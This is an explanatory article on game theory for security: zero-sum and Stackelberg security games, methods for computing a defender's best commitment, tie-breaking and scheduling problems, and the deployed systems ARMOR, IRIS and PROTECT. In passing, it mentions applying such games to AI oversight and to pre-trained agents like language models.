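# Game theory for security when the players are learning agents

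## Games, equilibrium and the security problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In security games, a branch of game theory, a defender has too few guards, patrols or inspectors to cover every target, and must allocate them knowing that an attacker will look for gaps when choosing where to strike. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built on such a game, in 2007 to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games for the oversight of AI systems, where the scarce resource might be the reviewers who test a system before its release.

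Most of the field's proofs are about equilibrium, a state in which no party would gain by changing only its own plan. Real attackers and defenders may still be learning, or may bring habits formed elsewhere, and then it is much less clear how useful the proofs are. One small game is enough to introduce the terms.

### One guard, two targets

Target A is worth 6 and target B is worth 3. Each day a single guard stands at one of them and an attacker strikes one of them. A strike where there is no guard wins the attacker the worth of the target and costs the defender the same amount. A strike where the guard stands wins nothing. The defender's losses are therefore:

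| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 3 |
| Guard at B | 6 | 0 |

The defender and the attacker are the *players*, and each player's *payoff* is what it ends up with. The game is *zero-sum* because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

If the guard always stands at A, the more valuable target, an attacker who has watched for a week strikes B every day, and the defender loses 3 a day. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker strikes A and the defender loses 6 a day. Williams's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer from the RAND Corporation, gives the standard solution, which is to choose with a chance device because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. A plan that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities is a *mixed strategy*, and a plan that always picks the same action is a *pure strategy*. Williams adds that the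 opponent may know the odds and every past move, as long as the next draw stays secret.

To find the right odds, let $p$ be the probability that the guard stands at A (the *coverage* of A). An attack on A succeeds when the guard is away, so the attacker gains $6(1-p)$ on average. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A, so the attacker gains $3p$ on average. The attacker's *best response*, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does, is whichever attack has the larger average gain. The defender wants to make that larger gain as small as possible. Raising $p$ lowers the gain from attacking A and raises the gain from attacking B, so the larger gain is smallest when the two are equal. Setting $6(1-p) = 3p$ gives $p = 2/3$, and the attacker then gains 2 on average from either attack. This is the defender's *minimax* strategy, the one that minimises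 the maximum expected loss.

The attacker can make the same calculation. Let $q$ be the probability of striking A. The attacker gains $3(1-q)$ on average against a guard at A, and $6q$ against a guard at B. The attacker maximizes the smaller of these gains by making them equal, at $q = 1/3$, which again gives 2. So the defender can hold the average loss to 2 and the attacker can secure an average gain of 2, whatever the other does. These two amounts are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, and the common amount is called the *value* of the game.

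The attacker should strike B, the less valuable target, two days in three. The guard is mostly at A, and the attacker's odds must make both posts equally good for the guard. Because a loss at A is twice as bad as a loss at B, the attacker must strike A half as often. Williams works through the same situation with installations worth 3 and 1, and finds that the defender should favour the more valuable one by 3 to 1 and the attacker should favour the less valuable one by the same odds.

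### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The pair just derived is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. With coverage of 2/3 at A, the attacker gets 2 from either target, and with strikes on A one day in three, the guard loses 2 at either post. This indifference also gives each player little reason to keep to the equilibrium odds, since the only drawback of other odds is that the opponent could exploit them.

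Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The proof assigns to each combination of strategies the set of all combinations in which every player best-responds to it. This set is convex (any blend of two members is also a member), and it varies with the starting combination without abrupt gaps. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination lies in its own set, which makes it an equilibrium because every player is already best-responding. The proof does not explain how players would reach an equilibrium, and Nash notes that outside the two-player zero-sum case, different equilibria may give the players different payoffs.

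Security games as people actually deploy them are not zero-sum, and this matters more than it might seem. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define the general case with four numbers per target: what each side gets from an attack on it when a guard is there and when none is. Their only restriction is that a guard helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They show that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable: if there are several, a defender's strategy from one and an attacker's from another still form an equilibrium, so nobody can pick the wrong one. (Whether the attacker sees the defender's odds before striking can matter in general, but in zero-sum games it makes no difference to the solution.)

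In one of their examples, a single guard protects three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for a capture at the first, second or third target, and nothing for a miss. In equilibrium, the guard covers each target a third of the time and the defender earns 6/11 on average. But the attacker, who does equally well anywhere, could strike only the first target, and the defender's average would fall to 1/3. To guarantee an average of 6/11 whatever the attacker does, the defender would have to cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 instead. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy here does not guarantee the equilibrium payoff against every possible opponent.

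### Exploitability and regret

*Exploitability* measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, beyond what equilibrium play would allow. It is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, which have a single equilibrium value to measure from. If the guard always stands at A, an attacker who has noticed wins 3, compared with 2 in equilibrium, so the strategy's exploitability is 1. Always standing at B has an exploitability of 4. Choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin has an exploitability of 1, the same as always standing at A, because an attacker who strikes A every day wins 3 on average.

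These are worst-case figures. Against an attacker who plays the equilibrium odds, a guard who never leaves A loses 3 on two days in three, an average of 2 per day, which is the same as the equilibrium guard loses. The equilibrium guard also loses an average of 2 against an attacker who strikes A every day, because the guard is absent from A one day in three. A guard who knew the attacker's habit would stay at A and lose nothing. Equilibrium play limits a player's average loss but does not exploit an opponent's mistakes.

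*Regret* looks back over a stretch of play instead. It is how much more a player would have earned by playing the single best fixed action all along. If $x_t$ is the player's action in round $t$, $y_t$ the opponent's, and $u$ the player's payoff, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x, y_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

Suppose the guard stands at A for ten days and the attacker strikes B on all ten. The defender has lost 30 but would have lost nothing with the guard at B, so the regret is 30, or 3 per round. The formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, which is a limitation because this attacker might well have moved to A if the guard had moved to B.

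A *no-regret learner* is a player whose average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero as play continues, whatever the opponent does. In the two-target game, if the attacker strikes A on a fraction $f$ of days, a guard who always stays at the better post loses the smaller of $3(1-f)$ and $6f$ per day on average, which is never more than 2. In the long run, a no-regret guard therefore loses at most 2 a day on average, and less against an attacker with a fixed preference.

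Low exploitability does not guarantee low regret, or vice versa. The equilibrium guard has zero exploitability, but its regret against an attacker who always strikes B is 2 per round indefinitely. Against the same attacker, a guard who gradually shifts to B and stays there brings average regret down to zero, but becomes highly exploitable because A is left unguarded.

### Why anyone would play an equilibrium

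The usual reasons for expecting equilibrium play are that players reason their way to it or that they learn their way to it. According to *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016), most economists have come to favour learning. Rush-hour commuters come close to an equilibrium, in that side streets rarely save any time over the congested highway, yet no commuter could have worked this out by thinking through everyone else's reasoning. In laboratory games, first-round choices do not usually look like Nash equilibrium, but in many games play moves towards it as people repeat the game and see results. Where there are several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, it is hard to see how players could settle on one by reasoning alone.

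Learning can also be risky. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest models of learning, a player tracks how often the opponent has taken each action and best-responds to those frequencies. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a clever opponent can exploit this rule because it is predictable. In the two-target game, a guard who follows it stands at A whenever past strikes on A number more than half of those on B, and otherwise at B. An attacker who knows this strikes the unguarded target each day. The strikes settle into the cycle A, B, B and every one succeeds, so the defender loses 12 every three days, or 4 a day. That is twice the value of the game and more than the defender would lose by never leaving A. Adding some randomness to the guard's response makes the rule harder to exploit.

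Learning can also lead to steady states that are not Nash equilibria, because players hold false beliefs about situations that never come up (Fudenberg and Levine, *Learning and Equilibrium*, 2009). For example, a burglar who mistakes a dummy camera for a real one never breaks in, and so never finds out that the camera is fake. In some games, learners never reach a steady state.

The two reasons also mix in practice, as a security example in the 2016 paper shows. Through the 1990s there were roughly 18 aircraft hijackings a year, and crews and passengers complied with the hijackers because decades of experience showed that compliance usually ended peacefully. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 attacked their hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began, because they had learned about the other planes from a few dozen telephone calls. With no repeated trials to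 learn from, they inferred that their hijackers were probably of the same kind as the others that morning. A simple learning rule would not have made that inference, and Fudenberg and Levine count this as a problem for learning theory because people are sophisticated in ways that are hard to model.

### Far from equilibrium

Distance from equilibrium is measured in payoffs rather than probabilities. It depends on how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. The players are at an equilibrium if none of them could gain anything, near one if each could gain only a little, and far from one if at least one could gain a lot.

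In a two-player zero-sum game, the amounts each player could gain by switching strategy alone add up to the sum of the two exploitabilities. Suppose the guard always stands at A and the attacker always strikes A. The guard's strategy has an exploitability of 1. The attacker's has an exploitability of 2, because a best-responding guard holds the attacker to 0 when equilibrium play would have secured 2. The total is 3, which is what the attacker would gain by switching to B, while the guard has nothing to gain. This situation is very good for the guard, who loses nothing. Being far from equilibrium means only that at least one player is forgoing a gain, and the definition does not determine how long that will continue.

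That depends on the kind of agent. A *learning agent* changes its strategy with experience in the game, so a learning attacker will probably try B before long. A *pre-trained agent* is one whose behaviour was mostly fixed by training on other data or tasks before the game began. If that training rewarded going for the biggest prize, the agent may strike A indefinitely. Neither of the usual reasons for expecting equilibrium covers a pre-trained agent, because it has not learned in this game and its ability to work out the right odds would have to be tested. Language models are the obvious example, though they fit the definition imperfectly because a model with fixed weights can still change its play in response to its prompt.

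*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, is a research agenda for securing systems of interacting AI agents. In the first version, which Christian Schroeder de Witt published alone in May 2025, he argued that three bodies of work each give only a partial view of pre-trained agents and of behaviour far from equilibrium. Work on security games covers what happens when the attacker best-responds. Static incentive design covers how self-interested parties behave under rules and payments fixed in advance, again at equilibrium. Multi-agent learning covers agents that are out of equilibrium, but mostly agents that the game itself is shaping.

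A later version, with about two dozen authors, has a blunter and vaguer sentence in the same place. It says that game theorists study security equilibria, mechanism designers study incentives and learning researchers study the dynamics of neural policies, but that "each of these addresses only a fragment." The passage no longer mentions pre-trained agents or distance from equilibrium. The criticism of security games has moved to the background section, where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues object that the classical models assume perfectly rational players, while real agents face computational costs. Their formal definition of a multi-agent system also describes the agents as typically able to adapt to one another's actions, which further blurs the line between learning and pre-trained agents.

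The first wording is more useful because it is specific enough to be shown wrong. Both versions assert the claim in an introduction without arguing for it, and the claim needs a qualification. In a zero-sum game the minimax guarantee holds against any attacker, so a defender who guards A two days in three loses no more than 2 a day on average, whether the attacker is a language model, a no-regret learner or choosing at random. The equilibrium calculation doesn't show which target a given pre-trained attacker will actually strike, or how much a defender could reduce its losses by knowing. In games that are not zero-sum, like the one with three targets, the guarantee itself may not hold.

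## Computing the defender's best commitment

Outside zero-sum games, a player can sometimes earn more than any Nash equilibrium offers by fixing a strategy first and letting the other side respond to it. The player who makes this *commitment* is the *leader*, and the one who responds is the *follower*. Korzhyk and colleagues show the advantage in a small game where the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

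| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play a, which gives 1 more than b in either column. The follower can predict this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, show what a leader gains from commitment, using a game in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. If the leader commits to b, the follower's best response is d and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to a mix of a and b. If the leader plays a with probability $p$, the follower gets $p$ from c and $1-p$ from d, so d remains a best response as long as $p$ is no more than 1/2. The leader then gets $3p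 + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which reaches 2.5 at $p = 1/2$.

The commitment has to be believable, because once the follower has settled on d, the leader would prefer to play a every time for a payoff of 3. A follower who expects that goes back to c. Security forces can make their commitment believable by sticking to it. If police use the same probabilities to choose each day's checkpoints for months, anyone who watches long enough can estimate those probabilities.

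The best mixed commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower would then pick a best response at least as good for the leader as the equilibrium one. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off than in equilibrium, as it does for the guard who always stands at A in the two-target game.

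### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Games with a leader and a follower are called Stackelberg games after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used one to argue that a firm gains by committing to a production level before its rival does. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender is the leader and chooses the probability of guarding each target. The attacker sees these probabilities before attacking.

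For a strike on target $t$, write $U_d^c(t)$ and $U_d^u(t)$ for the defender's payoffs with and without a guard there, and $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$ for the attacker's. If $c_t$ is the coverage of $t$, a strike there gives the two sides, on average,

$$U_d(c,t) = c_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t), \qquad U_a(c,t) = c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t).$$

A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* is a coverage plan together with a rule for the attacker's response, and it has to meet three conditions:

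1. Whatever the coverage, the attacker strikes a target that gives it the highest $U_a$.
2. If several targets tie for the highest, the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender.
3. Given that the attacker responds in this way, no other coverage would give the defender more.

The defender's payoff in this equilibrium is the *Stackelberg value* of the game.

The second condition is needed because the problem may otherwise have no solution, even though attackers have no reason to help defenders. Suppose the follower in the two-by-two game breaks ties against the leader. At $p = 1/2$ it then plays c, and the leader gets only 0.5. Any $p$ below 1/2 gives the leader $2 + p$, so the leader can always do better by moving $p$ closer to 1/2, and no best choice exists. If the follower instead breaks ties in the leader's favour, $p = 1/2$ gives the leader 2.5 and is the best choice.

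In the Stackelberg model, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to find its best commitment, and it may have to estimate them from past attacks. The attacker needs only to see the coverage. If both sides moved at once, the attacker would have to know the defender's payoffs to work out its equilibrium strategy, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice. They suggest this may be one reason deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

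### One linear program for each target

The difficulty in finding the best coverage is that the attacker's choice jumps. A small change in the odds can send it from one target to another, and the defender's payoff jumps too. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a way round this in 2006, which is to fix the attacker's choice before optimising. Pick a target $t^*$ and consider only the coverage plans that make $t^*$ a best response. With $K$ guards, each able to protect any one target, the best of those plans solves

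$$\max_c \; U_d(c,t^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_a(c,t^*) \ge U_a(c,t) \text{ for every } t, \quad \sum_t c_t \le K, \quad 0 \le c_t \le 1.$$

This is a *linear program*, meaning that the objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve even large linear programs quickly. The defender solves one for each target and keeps the plan with the highest payoff. Some targets are so unattractive to the attacker that no coverage makes them a best response, and their programs have no solution. The constraints use "greater than or equal to" because of the friendly tie-breaking, so $t^*$ counts as the attacker's choice even when it only ties.

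The two-by-two game needs two linear programs, one for each follower action. Suppose the leader plays a with probability $p$. Action c is a best response when $p \ge 1/2$. The leader's payoff is then $p$, so it chooses $p = 1$ and gets 1. Action d is a best response when $p \le 1/2$, and the leader's highest payoff is then 2.5, at $p = 1/2$. Since 2.5 is the larger payoff, the leader commits to playing a half the time.

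For two players whose actions fit in a table, computing the best commitment takes time polynomial in the size of the table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Commitment also removes the problem of two players aiming for different equilibria. Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* later merged the separate programs into one and used it to give an easy proof that the leader does at least as well as in any *correlated equilibrium*, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

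The method scales badly when the defender does not know which type of attacker to expect. An airport might face either smugglers or bombers, with different payoffs and known odds of each. Each type picks its own target, so the defender has to solve a separate linear program for every combination of choices. With 10 targets and 6 types, that is a million programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version of the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to many problems that have no known fast algorithm. Korzhyk and colleagues add that even a good approximation cannot be computed quickly in general, unless all of those problems can be solved quickly too. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the analysis to leaders who can also promise payments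 to the follower. Solving one linear program per follower action still works against a single known follower, but the problem is again NP-hard when the follower may be of several types.

DOBSS, a solver that Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues published in 2008, makes many of these cases manageable. It uses a *mixed-integer* linear program, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Each of these represents one attacker type choosing one target, so the example above needs 60 of them instead of a million separate programs. The software can discard a whole group of combinations at once if even the best one could not beat a plan it has already found. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of types.

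### Games too large to write down

DOBSS also works from a complete list of the defender's pure strategies, which can be long. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to post 10 guards among 100 targets. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) mentions a model for screening airline passengers in which the defender has more than $10^{33}$ strategies.

The linear program above avoids the list by working directly with coverage, which takes 100 numbers instead of 17 trillion. This works when each guard protects one target and can go anywhere, because the defender can then mix postings to achieve any coverage that adds up to no more than the number of guards. An even faster method skips the linear programs. It starts with the target that the attacker wants most and adds coverage until the next target is equally attractive. It then adds coverage to both,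 keeping them equally attractive, until a third target matches them, and so on until the guards run out.

Coverage can be misleading when there are *scheduling constraints*, which are limits on the sets of targets that a guard can protect together. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, one patrol can protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, while another can protect 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Suppose each patrol chooses between its two routes by tossing a coin. The chosen routes always share exactly one target and leave one unprotected, so each target is protected with probability 3/4. Adding the two patrols' probabilities of visiting a target, which are 1/2 each, would wrongly imply that all four targets are always protected.

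When scheduling constraints rule out the simple approach, an algorithm can start by solving a small version of the game that includes only a few of the possible schedules. It then searches for the schedule that would improve the solution most, adds it, and solves again, stopping when no schedule would help. It usually needs only a tiny fraction of the full list. Sinha and colleagues also describe methods that start from the simple coverage solution and build achievable plans around it, and others that merge similar actions to get a smaller game. The solution of the smaller game may not be the best one for the original.

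### Ties in a game with four targets

The survey's main example has four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect any one target:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

To hold the attacker's average payoff at target $t$ down to some level $v$, the defender needs a coverage of

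$$c_t = \frac{U_a^u(t) - v}{U_a^u(t) - U_a^c(t)}.$$

For $v = 0$ this gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 2. The defender therefore cannot push the attacker's expected payoff below 0 at every target without a third guard. Sinha and colleagues give this coverage as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

Each of the four linear programs assumes the attacker will strike a different target, but all four give the same coverage. The defender puts as much coverage as possible on the assumed target. This makes that target less attractive to the attacker, so the defender must also cover the other three until they are no more attractive. The guards run out when the attacker's expected payoff is 0 at all four targets. The defender then gets −0.5 if the attacker strikes target 1, about −1.67 at target 2, −1.5 at target 3 and about −4.67 at target 4. If the attacker picks one of the four at random,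 the defender gets about −2.08 on average. The Stackelberg value is the best of these figures, −0.5, but the defender gets it only if the attacker, who is indifferent among the four targets, strikes target 1.

Ties like this are normal. Any coverage beyond what is needed to make a target unattractive would be more useful elsewhere, so good solutions tend to leave the attacker indifferent between several targets.

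The usual justification for the friendly tie-breaking rule is that the defender can break the tie itself. If it shifts 0.01 of coverage from target 1 and spreads it evenly over the other three, the attacker gets 0.02 on average from target 1 and less than 0 from the others, so it strictly prefers target 1. The defender then gets −0.51, and it can get as close to −0.5 as it likes by making the shift smaller.

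This works if the attacker responds exactly and the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. If an uncovered target 4 is really worth 10.5 to the attacker instead of 10, the attacker prefers it to target 1 even after the shift, and the defender gets −4.64. An attacker who makes small mistakes could do the same damage. In this game, a shift of 0.1 gives the defender some protection. It lowers the defender's payoff by only another 0.09, and the attacker would still choose target 1 despite the error about target 4. In practice, it would therefore be sensible to use a larger shift than the "arbitrarily small" one in the theory.

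### When a small shift cannot break the tie

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, raise an objection that applies even when the attacker responds perfectly and the defender knows every payoff. The shift requires the defender to lower the coverage of one target without lowering the coverage of others, and scheduling constraints can make that impossible. They give this example:

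| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

The defender has a single patrol, which can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. Let $p$ be the probability that it covers targets 1, 2 and 3. The attacker's expected payoff is then $1-2p$ from attacking target 1, $2(1-2p)$ from target 2, $3(1-2p)$ from target 3 and $12p-8$ from target 4.

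At $p = 1/2$ the attacker gets 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from target 4. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker strikes target 2, which gives the defender 50. But no value of $p$ makes target 2 strictly best for the attacker. If $p$ is slightly below 1/2, the attacker's payoffs from the first three targets are positive and target 3 has the largest. If $p$ is slightly above 1/2, those payoffs are negative and target 1 has the smallest loss. In either case the defender gets roughly 0.

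Guo and colleagues call a target *inducible* if some coverage makes it the attacker's only best response. They treat targets that the attacker can never tell apart as one. They define the *utility guarantee* of a strategy as the payoff the defender can secure by playing arbitrarily close to it, even if the attacker breaks any remaining ties in the worst way for the defender. The strategy with the highest guarantee is their *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. In this example, the defender should raise $p$ to just above 9/14, which makes target 4 the attacker's only best response and gives the defender about 8.8. This is far less than 50, but it doesn't depend on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favour.

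The repair first solves a linear program for each target to find the largest margin by which that target can beat all the others. If the margin is zero, the target is not inducible, and the algorithm drops it from the list of possible strikes. The usual method then runs on the remaining targets. In the paper's tests, this took almost the same time as computing the ordinary equilibrium.

To see how often the problem arises, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols, and schedules that covered 24 to 42 targets each. They tested ten settings, with 50 games in each. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium overstated the payoff that its strategy could guarantee the defender in 18% to 38% of games, but a different strategy had a better guarantee in only 4% to 14% of games. So in most of the games where the payoff was overstated, the equilibrium strategy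 still had the best guarantee. The overstatement still matters if an agency uses the payoff to decide how many patrols to buy. The percentages are weak evidence about any particular port or airline, because the schedules and payoffs were random.

When several coverage plans are equally good for the defender, analysts sometimes use *equilibrium refinement* to pick the one that performs best if the attacker makes a mistake. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (2018) shows that existing refinement methods can also fail under scheduling constraints.

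### If the attacker cannot watch

Surveillance takes time and money, and some security measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. An attacker may therefore strike without knowing the defender's probabilities. The game is then effectively simultaneous, and Nash equilibrium is the natural standard. In general, a defender who does not know whether the attacker has observed its strategy faces a dilemma. In the two-by-two game, a leader who plays the even mix gets 0.5 if the follower cannot see it and expects a, whereas playing a would have given the leader 1.

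Korzhyk and colleagues prove that security games often avoid this difficulty. In the first of two steps, they show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its *minimax* strategies, here the coverage plans that minimise the attacker's highest achievable payoff. The proof compares the game with a zero-sum version in which the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's become their negatives. The attacker has the same best responses in both games, so only the defender's side needs checking.

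Let $\Delta U_d(t)$ be the amount by which a guard at $t$ helps the defender if the attacker strikes there, and $\Delta U_a(t)$ the amount by which it hurts the attacker. If the attacker strikes target $i$ with probability $a_i$, the defender prefers coverage $c$ to coverage $c'$ when

$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i - c'_i)\,\Delta U_d(t_i) > 0.$$

In the twin, $\Delta U_a$ takes the place of $\Delta U_d$. Now multiply each attack probability by $\Delta U_d(t_i)/\Delta U_a(t_i)$ and rescale so that they add up to 1. Against these new probabilities, the defender in the twin ranks all coverage plans just as the defender in the original game does against the old ones. Every equilibrium of one game therefore matches an equilibrium of the other with the same coverage. In a zero-sum game Nash and minimax strategies coincide, so the defender's Nash strategies in the original game are minimax strategies too.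 (The interchangeability of equilibria, mentioned in the previous section, follows from the same matching.)

The second step links minimax to commitment. It assumes that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, a condition Korzhyk and colleagues call SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"). Suppose some commitment lets the attacker gain more than the minimax level. The defender could instead start from a minimax plan, under which no target gives the attacker more than that level, and then reduce coverage of the attacker's favourite targets under the original commitment until each gives slightly more than the minimax level. SSAS lets the defender do this without changing the coverage of the other targets. The chosen targets are again the attacker's favourites, but each has more coverage than it had under the original commitment. The defender is better off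 whichever one the attacker strikes, so the original commitment was not the best available.

Together, the two steps mean that every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy under SSAS, so the defender can choose its coverage without knowing whether the attacker will observe it. In the simplest setting, where the guards are interchangeable and each covers one target, there is almost always only one such coverage.

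The defender's payoff may still depend on whether the attacker watches. In the four-target game, an attacker playing its Nash strategy strikes targets 1 to 4 with probabilities of 24/59, 24/59, 8/59 and 3/59. The defender's best coverage is the same as before, but its average payoff is about −1.32, compared with close to −0.5 against a watching attacker steered to target 1.

SSAS also rules out the problem that Guo and colleagues found, as long as the target that the attacker is supposed to strike has some coverage to take away. Whether SSAS holds in practice is partly a matter of judgement. It holds trivially for a checkpoint at a single airport terminal. It generally fails for air marshals, because they have to fly complete tours that bring them home. In principle a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to be ready to sit through a hijacking on that leg,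 and attackers would have to believe this. Korzhyk and colleagues list ports among the places where SSAS holds, while Guo and colleagues use port patrols as an example of restricted schedules. The answer for ports depends on whether a boat can pass a target without protecting it.

### Where commitment and equilibrium part ways

Without SSAS, the best commitment and the Nash strategy can be far apart. In a counterexample from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

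| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1. If the guard covers the first pair with probability $p$, the attacker gets $5 - 3p$ from target 1 and $4 - p$ from target 2, so it is willing to strike target 1 as long as $p$ is no more than 1/2. The best commitment is therefore $p = 1/2$, which gives the defender 9.5. Covering the first pair more often would drive the attacker to target 2, so the guard goes to targets 3 and 4 half the time, even though no sensible attacker would strike them.

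If the attacker cannot watch, the defender gains nothing by guarding targets 3 and 4. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender plays the commitment strategy but the attacker cannot see it and still strikes target 2, the defender gets −2.5, only 0.5 less. Playing the Nash strategy against an attacker that can watch is a much larger mistake, because the defender gets −2 when it could have had 9.5.

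Such games seem to be uncommon when the attacker strikes one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings and checked whether the commitment strategy was also a Nash strategy. With schedules of two or three targets, the check failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the defender had more schedules to choose from. This does not conflict with the higher percentages from Guo and colleagues, who used much longer schedules and measured whether the defender could actually obtain the equilibrium payoff.

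Failures are much more common if the attacker can strike two or three targets at once, and SSAS no longer prevents them. Suppose one guard protects three targets against an attacker who strikes two. The defender loses 11 from a strike on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. A strike on either of the other targets loses the defender 3 if that target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker gets 3 from target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and gets 2 from each of the others if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded.

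When the attacker watches, the guard should spend two-thirds of its time at target 1. That makes target 1 no more attractive than the others, so the defender can steer the attacker towards targets 2 and 3, and the average loss is 5. When the attacker cannot watch, the guard deters nobody, and standing at target 1 reduces the loss from a strike there by only 1. In equilibrium, the guard therefore never goes there, the attacker always strikes it, and the defender's average loss is 12.5. Only deterrence depends on the guard being seen, and with several simultaneous strikes, the coverage that best deters attacks can differ from the coverage that best stops them.

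Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game for cases where the defender is unsure whether the attacker can see its coverage probabilities. The attacker sees them with some known probability. The game reduces to the Stackelberg model when that probability is 1 and to the Nash model when it is 0. If one strategy is best in both models, it is also an equilibrium strategy for every probability in between. Otherwise, the right coverage may match neither model. They present the larger game as a starting point for research and note that solving it by testing a grid of possible coverage plans would not scale well.

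### ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT

Three systems in the United States use these methods daily. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at the Los Angeles airport. Each covers one place, so SSAS holds and the theory's strongest results apply. IRIS, which the air marshals have used since 2009, assigns marshals to tours of flights, usually an outward flight and a return. A marshal's location and working hours limit which tours are possible. PROTECT produces random patrol schedules for the Coast Guard in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

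Sinha and colleagues count such systems among the most successful real-world applications of game theory. As evidence for these three, they cite where and when agencies adopted them, but they give no figures for attacks prevented or deterred. Adoption shows that the software could cope with real constraints and that agencies were willing to rely on it, but it is much weaker evidence that the schedules reduced the risk of attack. Direct evidence would be hard to get, because terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one would prove little, and the attacks that a patrol deters leave no record.

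Researchers have also compared the strong Stackelberg payoff with the payoffs from schedules made by people or simple rules. Guo and colleagues warn that these comparisons may be unsafe, citing the original papers on ARMOR and IRIS. If the defender cannot actually induce the equilibrium payoff, the comparison unfairly favors the equilibrium. Their own theorem largely answers this objection for ARMOR, whose schedules cover single targets. The objection is more serious for IRIS, although failures may be rarer there than in the random games because the marshals' tours are short and many tours are possible. Even a fair comparison assumes that the attacker has the specified payoffs and responds perfectly, so it measures how well a schedule would do against the attacker in the model.

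## Modelling attackers who make mistakes

The methods so far assume that the attacker best-responds, even when the best target is worth only a hundredth of a point more than the next. People are not that exact, so researchers replace the best response with a *response function*, which maps the defender's coverage to a probability of attack for each target. The defender then looks for the coverage with the highest average payoff over those probabilities.

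### Quantal response

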